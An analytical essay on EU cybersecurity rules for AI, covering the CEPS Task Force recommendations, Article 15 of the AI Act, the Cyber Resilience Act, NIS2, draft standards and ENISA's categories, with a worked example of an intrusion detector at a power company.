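Recommendation 12 is to test whether an AI system is suitable before putting it into use. Everyone involved in the project should weigh the system's value, how easy it is to attack, the damage an attack could do, what would be lost by going without it, and the alternatives. Besides accepting or rejecting the system, an organisation could adopt it with more human control. The criteria are unweighted, and two overlap, because what is lost by going without a system is largely its value. The criterion on alternatives may be the most useful, since Pupillo and colleagues think many companies adopt AI for the sake of their reputation without considering other options.

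Some Task Force members feared that compulsory testing would stifle innovation, a reasonable concern given that the testing proposal, as worded, makes no exception for trivial uses. But Pupillo and colleagues say elsewhere that security requirements should depend on the risk of a product's intended use, and applying that principle to testing would answer most of the objection.

Recommendation 13 is that companies install mechanisms to detect attacks and trigger a fallback plan. Some Task Force members thought the technology was immature, and the report's threat model supports their view, because a system that monitors a complex AI must itself be complex and may also have flaws. Handing control to a person is not always a safe fallback. A driver with only a few seconds' notice is unlikely to keep the car on the road, though professional truck drivers in simulators coped well when they had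 enough warning and the situation wasn't critical. The research on poisoned language models suggests that the doubts about detection are still partly justified, but they are a reason to combine detection with other defences rather than abandon it.

Part III details recommendation 14, on a secure development life cycle. At the start, developers decide how much autonomy the system will have, and they reassess the risks if that changes. During design, they analyse the attack surface and plan a way to shut the system down. While building it, they save successive versions of the model so they can return to one from before an attack. Pupillo and colleagues draw the cycle with six stages, including testing, but their stage-by-stage checklist skips from building to deployment.

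Under Recommendation 15, developers should log who changed what, when and why, and document the origin of software and training data, the training procedure and the tests. For uses where lives are at stake, such as surgical robots, they should also log the system's operation in depth. The recommendation allows lighter logging for less critical uses so that the cost doesn't put small companies at a disadvantage. The work of Clarke and colleagues adds a reason to record the whole mixture of training data, because knowing the origin of each part isn't enough to tell how the parts interact.

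The members who thought test records intrusive were especially concerned about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Privacy rules can also hinder defenders. Abtahi and colleagues argue that limits on comparing patients' records across institutions make poisoning harder to detect, and estimate that detection commonly takes six to twelve months. Their estimate is uncertain because their attack scenarios are hypothetical, but the conflict between privacy and detection is real. Giving a trusted third party access to the data instead of publishing it, as Recommendation 16 on auditing suggests, could ease that conflict.

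Recommendation 16 is mainly that investigators, including courts, should be able to reconstruct a model's state at the moment it failed. The members' doubts about feasibility and cost are most convincing for evolving systems, where this could mean storing many versions of the model.

Recommendation 17 is that organisations should prepare a plan for responding to attacks and map which of their systems share a dataset or model. No one recorded an objection to it. Making the map takes little work compared with a full audit. If someone finds poisoned records in a shared dataset, the organisation can use the map to identify other models that may need retraining.

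## The distinction in EU law and at ENISA

EU law treats the two halves of the CEPS distinction differently. For cybersecurity for AI, the AI Act requires suppliers of some AI systems to protect those systems from attack. EU law treats AI for cybersecurity mainly as something for governments and companies to encourage, and much of it is exempt from the AI Act's strictest rules.

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, five weeks before CEPS published its final report. In the report, Pupillo and colleagues call the proposal's cybersecurity rules "a fundamental step" but argue that the text could state more clearly what else suppliers must do to secure an AI system. They offer their recommendations as guidance on these additional measures.

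### Article 15

Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, applies only to high-risk AI systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include safety components in robot-assisted surgery, software that sorts job applications, and safety components in critical infrastructure.

Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and other ways to measure performance. Paragraph 3 requires suppliers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Paragraph 4 covers robustness, which here means the system's resistance to errors and faults. It mentions backups and fail-safe plans, and requires safeguards for systems that keep learning, so that biased outputs don't become inputs for later decisions.

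Paragraph 5 contains the rules on cybersecurity for AI. A high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised people to exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

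The Act requires more than the Commission proposed in 2021. The draft, quoted in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), did not mention model poisoning or confidentiality. It also required suppliers only to prevent and control attacks, while the final version adds detecting, responding to and resolving them. By including confidentiality, the Act covers the theft of a model or its training data, which the CEPS definition of an attack leaves out.

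Recital 76 adds that attackers may target the training data, the trained model, or the ordinary software and hardware the system runs on. Recitals explain a law but do not create duties of their own.

Other parts of the Act help with security. Bezombes and colleagues point out that human oversight can reveal strange behaviour caused by an attack, and that good records of where data came from make poisoning harder. The Act's rules on logs and documentation resemble CEPS recommendation 15.

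The same ENISA paper points out that Article 15 applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The Act bases this classification on a system's purpose and its implications for health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas security specialists normally judge a risk by how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. A company selling an easily fooled spam filter therefore has no duty under Article 15 to improve it.

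### How suppliers can show compliance

A supplier can follow a harmonised standard, which the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. It can also obtain a certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme, as long as the certificate covers what Article 15 requires.

A third route is through the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets that regulation's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved this rule into the main text to make it more visible. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness, and it applies only as far as the supplier's formal declaration covers the Article 15 cybersecurity requirements. A product with good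 ordinary security but no protection against poisoning should therefore not qualify.

Under Recital 78, the AI Act's procedure normally applies where the two laws' inspections overlap, but a supplier cannot use self-assessment under that Act to avoid stricter checks that the Cyber Resilience Act requires for important or critical products. Under the same recital, the Commission should also cooperate with ENISA on the cybersecurity of AI systems.

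The standard for paragraph 5 is still a draft. prEN 18282 (2026), *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, went out for comment in May. Its central chapter follows the wording of the law, with separate sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each problem listed in paragraph 5. The draft also covers threats to generative AI and tests in which people act as attackers.

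DIN, the German standards institute, describes the draft as addressing cybersecurity for AI systems "and not conventional cybersecurity". A supplier that follows the draft will still need other standards for the ordinary attack surface, which recital 76 and the CEPS report both include in the cybersecurity of AI systems.

DIN accepted comments until 15 July 2026. By October, CEN and CENELEC had completed only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month. They had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. To speed up the work, they decided that AI standards could skip the final vote if members responded positively to the draft (CEN and CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But comments on a draft that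 skips the vote have to wait for the next version, so the first edition may contain mistakes that someone has already pointed out.

Article 15 does not yet bind anyone, partly because the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

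Certification, which CEPS wanted ENISA to coordinate, has also been slow. In January 2025 ENISA was still studying possible strategies. *AI and Cybersecurity*, a presentation for the agency (Pascu, 2025), lists retraining and continuous learning among the challenges. A certificate describes the tested model, and a system that keeps learning may soon differ from it. Bezombes and colleagues suggested in 2023 that such systems would need continuous validation and perhaps continuous certification, but thought the methods still needed research.

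### General-purpose models

The Council and Parliament added rules for general-purpose AI models, including large language models, after the Commission's proposal. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Under Article 55, providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. They must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Recital 115 mentions leaks, theft and the circumvention of safeguards. These duties have applied since August 2025, so for now the Act protects the most powerful models better than it protects high-risk systems.

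Recital 110 also includes offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, among the systemic risks of these models. A provider therefore has to protect its model from attackers and also limit how much the model helps them attack others. The CEPS report covers these tasks in different parts, but the second depends on the first, because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards.

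### Encouraging defensive AI

The NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, is the EU's main law on the cybersecurity of essential services. Its recital 51 calls on governments to encourage the use of AI that could improve the detection and prevention of cyberattacks. Recital 89 advises companies to consider such tools where appropriate, but neither recital requires anyone to buy them.

Political interest has grown since then. A 2026 policy document in the register of the Council of the EU calls advanced AI-enabled cyber capabilities "a critical asset" for the Union's security.

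The AI Act helps defensive AI mainly by keeping it out of the high-risk category. Recital 55 explains which AI systems in critical infrastructure are safety components, and therefore high-risk. It gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example and excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

### An intrusion detector in a power company

If a power company buys an AI anomaly detector to monitor the network that controls its substations, several laws could require someone to protect the detector itself.

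Under recital 55, the detector is not a safety component, so Article 15 should not apply. The 2026 amendments make this a little less certain. The European Parliament and Council of the EU rewrote the definition to focus on systems that could harm people or property, and excluded systems used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency. But they also stated that an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A detector that misses an attack could contribute to a blackout that cuts power to medical equipment in people's homes.

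An ordinary detector is probably still exempt, because its failure harms no one unless an attacker also acts, and because the amendments were meant to narrow the high-risk category. The case for exemption is weaker if the detector can disconnect equipment by itself. A false alarm could then cut off the power without any attacker, and it would be harder to argue that the system serves only cybersecurity. In the terms of the 3R model, tools for response are therefore less likely to be exempt than tools for detection.

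The Cyber Resilience Act applies more clearly. It puts intrusion detection systems in a group of important products that need an outside assessment. As adopted, it applies in full from December 2027. Suppliers must base their security measures on a risk assessment, but the essential requirements don't mention data poisoning, so protection against it depends largely on whether the supplier and the assessor think of it.

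The Cyber Resilience Act covers products supplied on the market. If the company built the detector itself, as CEPS recommends, no one would have to assess it under the Act.

NIS2 would still apply through national law, because it covers electricity companies. The company must manage the risks to its networks, including those from suppliers and purchased systems, and give the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. If the detector's data can identify people, for instance through employees' network addresses, data protection law applies too. If the supplier built the detector on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the model's provider has the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act.

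The same company might use AI to shut down equipment before it overheats and injures someone. That system would be a safety component, and from December 2027 Article 15 would require its supplier to protect it against poisoning and adversarial examples. Futurium's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity* describes an ENISA case study on AI that forecasts demand. A system that only does this would probably not be high-risk.

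The exemption for cybersecurity tools has a practical justification, because some vendors retrain their models daily and the full set of high-risk rules could delay urgent updates. But the exemption also means the AI Act's specific protections against poisoning and adversarial examples don't cover the defensive systems Taddeo was most concerned about. Lawmakers could have applied those protections, which are in paragraph 5, to these tools without the rest of the high-risk rules.

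### Criticism of the law

Article 15 of the AI Act puts accidental failures under robustness and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, connect this division to machine learning research, which uses "robustness" for both and distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial robustness. Bezombes and colleagues also treat cybersecurity as one aspect of robustness. The boundary matters legally because compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can count as compliance with the article's cybersecurity requirements but not with its robustness requirements. A supplier often can't tell sabotage from accident, so it may not know which paragraph of Article 15 it has failed to satisfy.

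Still, separate paragraphs make sense, because protection against accidents may not stop a deliberate attack. The solution is probably to test the two together, as Bezombes and colleagues suggest when they warn against AI specialists and security specialists writing separate standards. CEN and CENELEC assigned the draft cybersecurity standard to a joint working group within their AI committee, which may reduce that risk.

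Vagueness is a more serious problem. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, through "appropriate" solutions, with specific protections "where appropriate". Flexible wording is useful when attacks change quickly. Prompt injection, for example, is not on the list in paragraph 5 but can count as an input designed to make a model err. But suppliers need the standard to know what level of security is enough, and they don't have it yet.

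Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite objection, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She also calls the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they merely bought Brussels time. Lawmakers defend the amendments by saying that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than they expected, and a delay does address that problem. The new definition of a safety component is also a real change for cybersecurity, because it affects which systems Article 15 protects.

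These objections are all to the law, and they don't show that CEPS was wrong to separate AI for cybersecurity from cybersecurity for AI. The debate about Article 15 has mostly been about the distinction between attacks and accidents.

### ENISA's categories

ENISA has used several versions of the division. Bezombes and colleagues add a third dimension, the malicious use of AI. They also define the cybersecurity of AI in two senses. The narrow sense covers protecting an AI system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the broad sense adds features such as data quality, human oversight and transparency. The broad sense brings back the idea of trustworthiness, although CEPS wanted standards to refer to reliability instead.

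Three months later, ENISA published *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Research* (Ntalampiras, Misuraca and Rossel, 2023), a research brief that divides the subject into only two dimensions. One covers the use of AI for protection, and the other covers both securing AI and its malicious use. CEPS instead discusses malicious use alongside defensive AI, and this disagreement strengthens the case for a third category for malicious use.

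The ENISA Advisory Group, a panel of outside experts, returned to three dimensions in June 2025. In *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI*, Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) focus on cybersecurity for AI and leave the other two dimensions to an annex of ideas for later. (Ana Ferreira is not the CEPS rapporteur, Afonso Ferreira.) They want ENISA to publish minimum security standards for AI systems, a risk worksheet for small companies, and a process for reporting vulnerabilities. The paper is advice to ENISA, not the agency's official position.

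They also recommend standard contract clauses on AI security for governments that buy AI. CEPS lists its similar proposal under "AI for cybersecurity", where it fits less well.

But the group's annex has the same overlap as the CEPS recommendations. Under AI to support cybersecurity, it suggests promoting "reliable and secure" defensive tools, and guidance on building them in compliance with the AI Act. Under malicious use, Beltrán Pardo and colleagues question the category itself, asking whether a deepfake that misleads the public is a cyberattack and whether it matters that an attacker used AI. The use of AI often won't matter to the victim, for example when a password is stolen, but it matters more to someone deciding whether to restrict a model.

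### Evidence of influence

These similarities don't show that CEPS influenced ENISA. Bezombes and colleagues credit the three dimensions to ENISA's 2021 report *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues, who don't mention CEPS, credit them to ENISA's December 2020 report on AI threats, which came out before the final CEPS report. ENISA had also already set up a working group on "Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence" to help it map those threats, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA launches working group on AI cybersecurity*.

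The CEPS Task Force had used almost the same phrase for a meeting in December 2019, so ideas could have passed in either direction before anyone published a report. There was certainly contact, since Apostolos Malatras was ENISA's observer on the Task Force and later supported the Advisory Group's work on its 2025 paper. But people who work on the same subject in the same city network can easily arrive at two such simple headings independently.

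The evidence that the Task Force influenced the AI Act is also weak. Its final report came too late to affect the proposal, though it had presented its earlier paper to Commission officials in January 2020. The final wording of Article 15 did move in the direction CEPS wanted, by adding detection and response, but many other organisations also advised the Council and Parliament during the three years of negotiation, so the change alone doesn't show whose advice they took. The European Defence Agency, a Task Force member, hosts the report on its website, which is evidence that the report circulated among EU bodies but not that it changed what they did.
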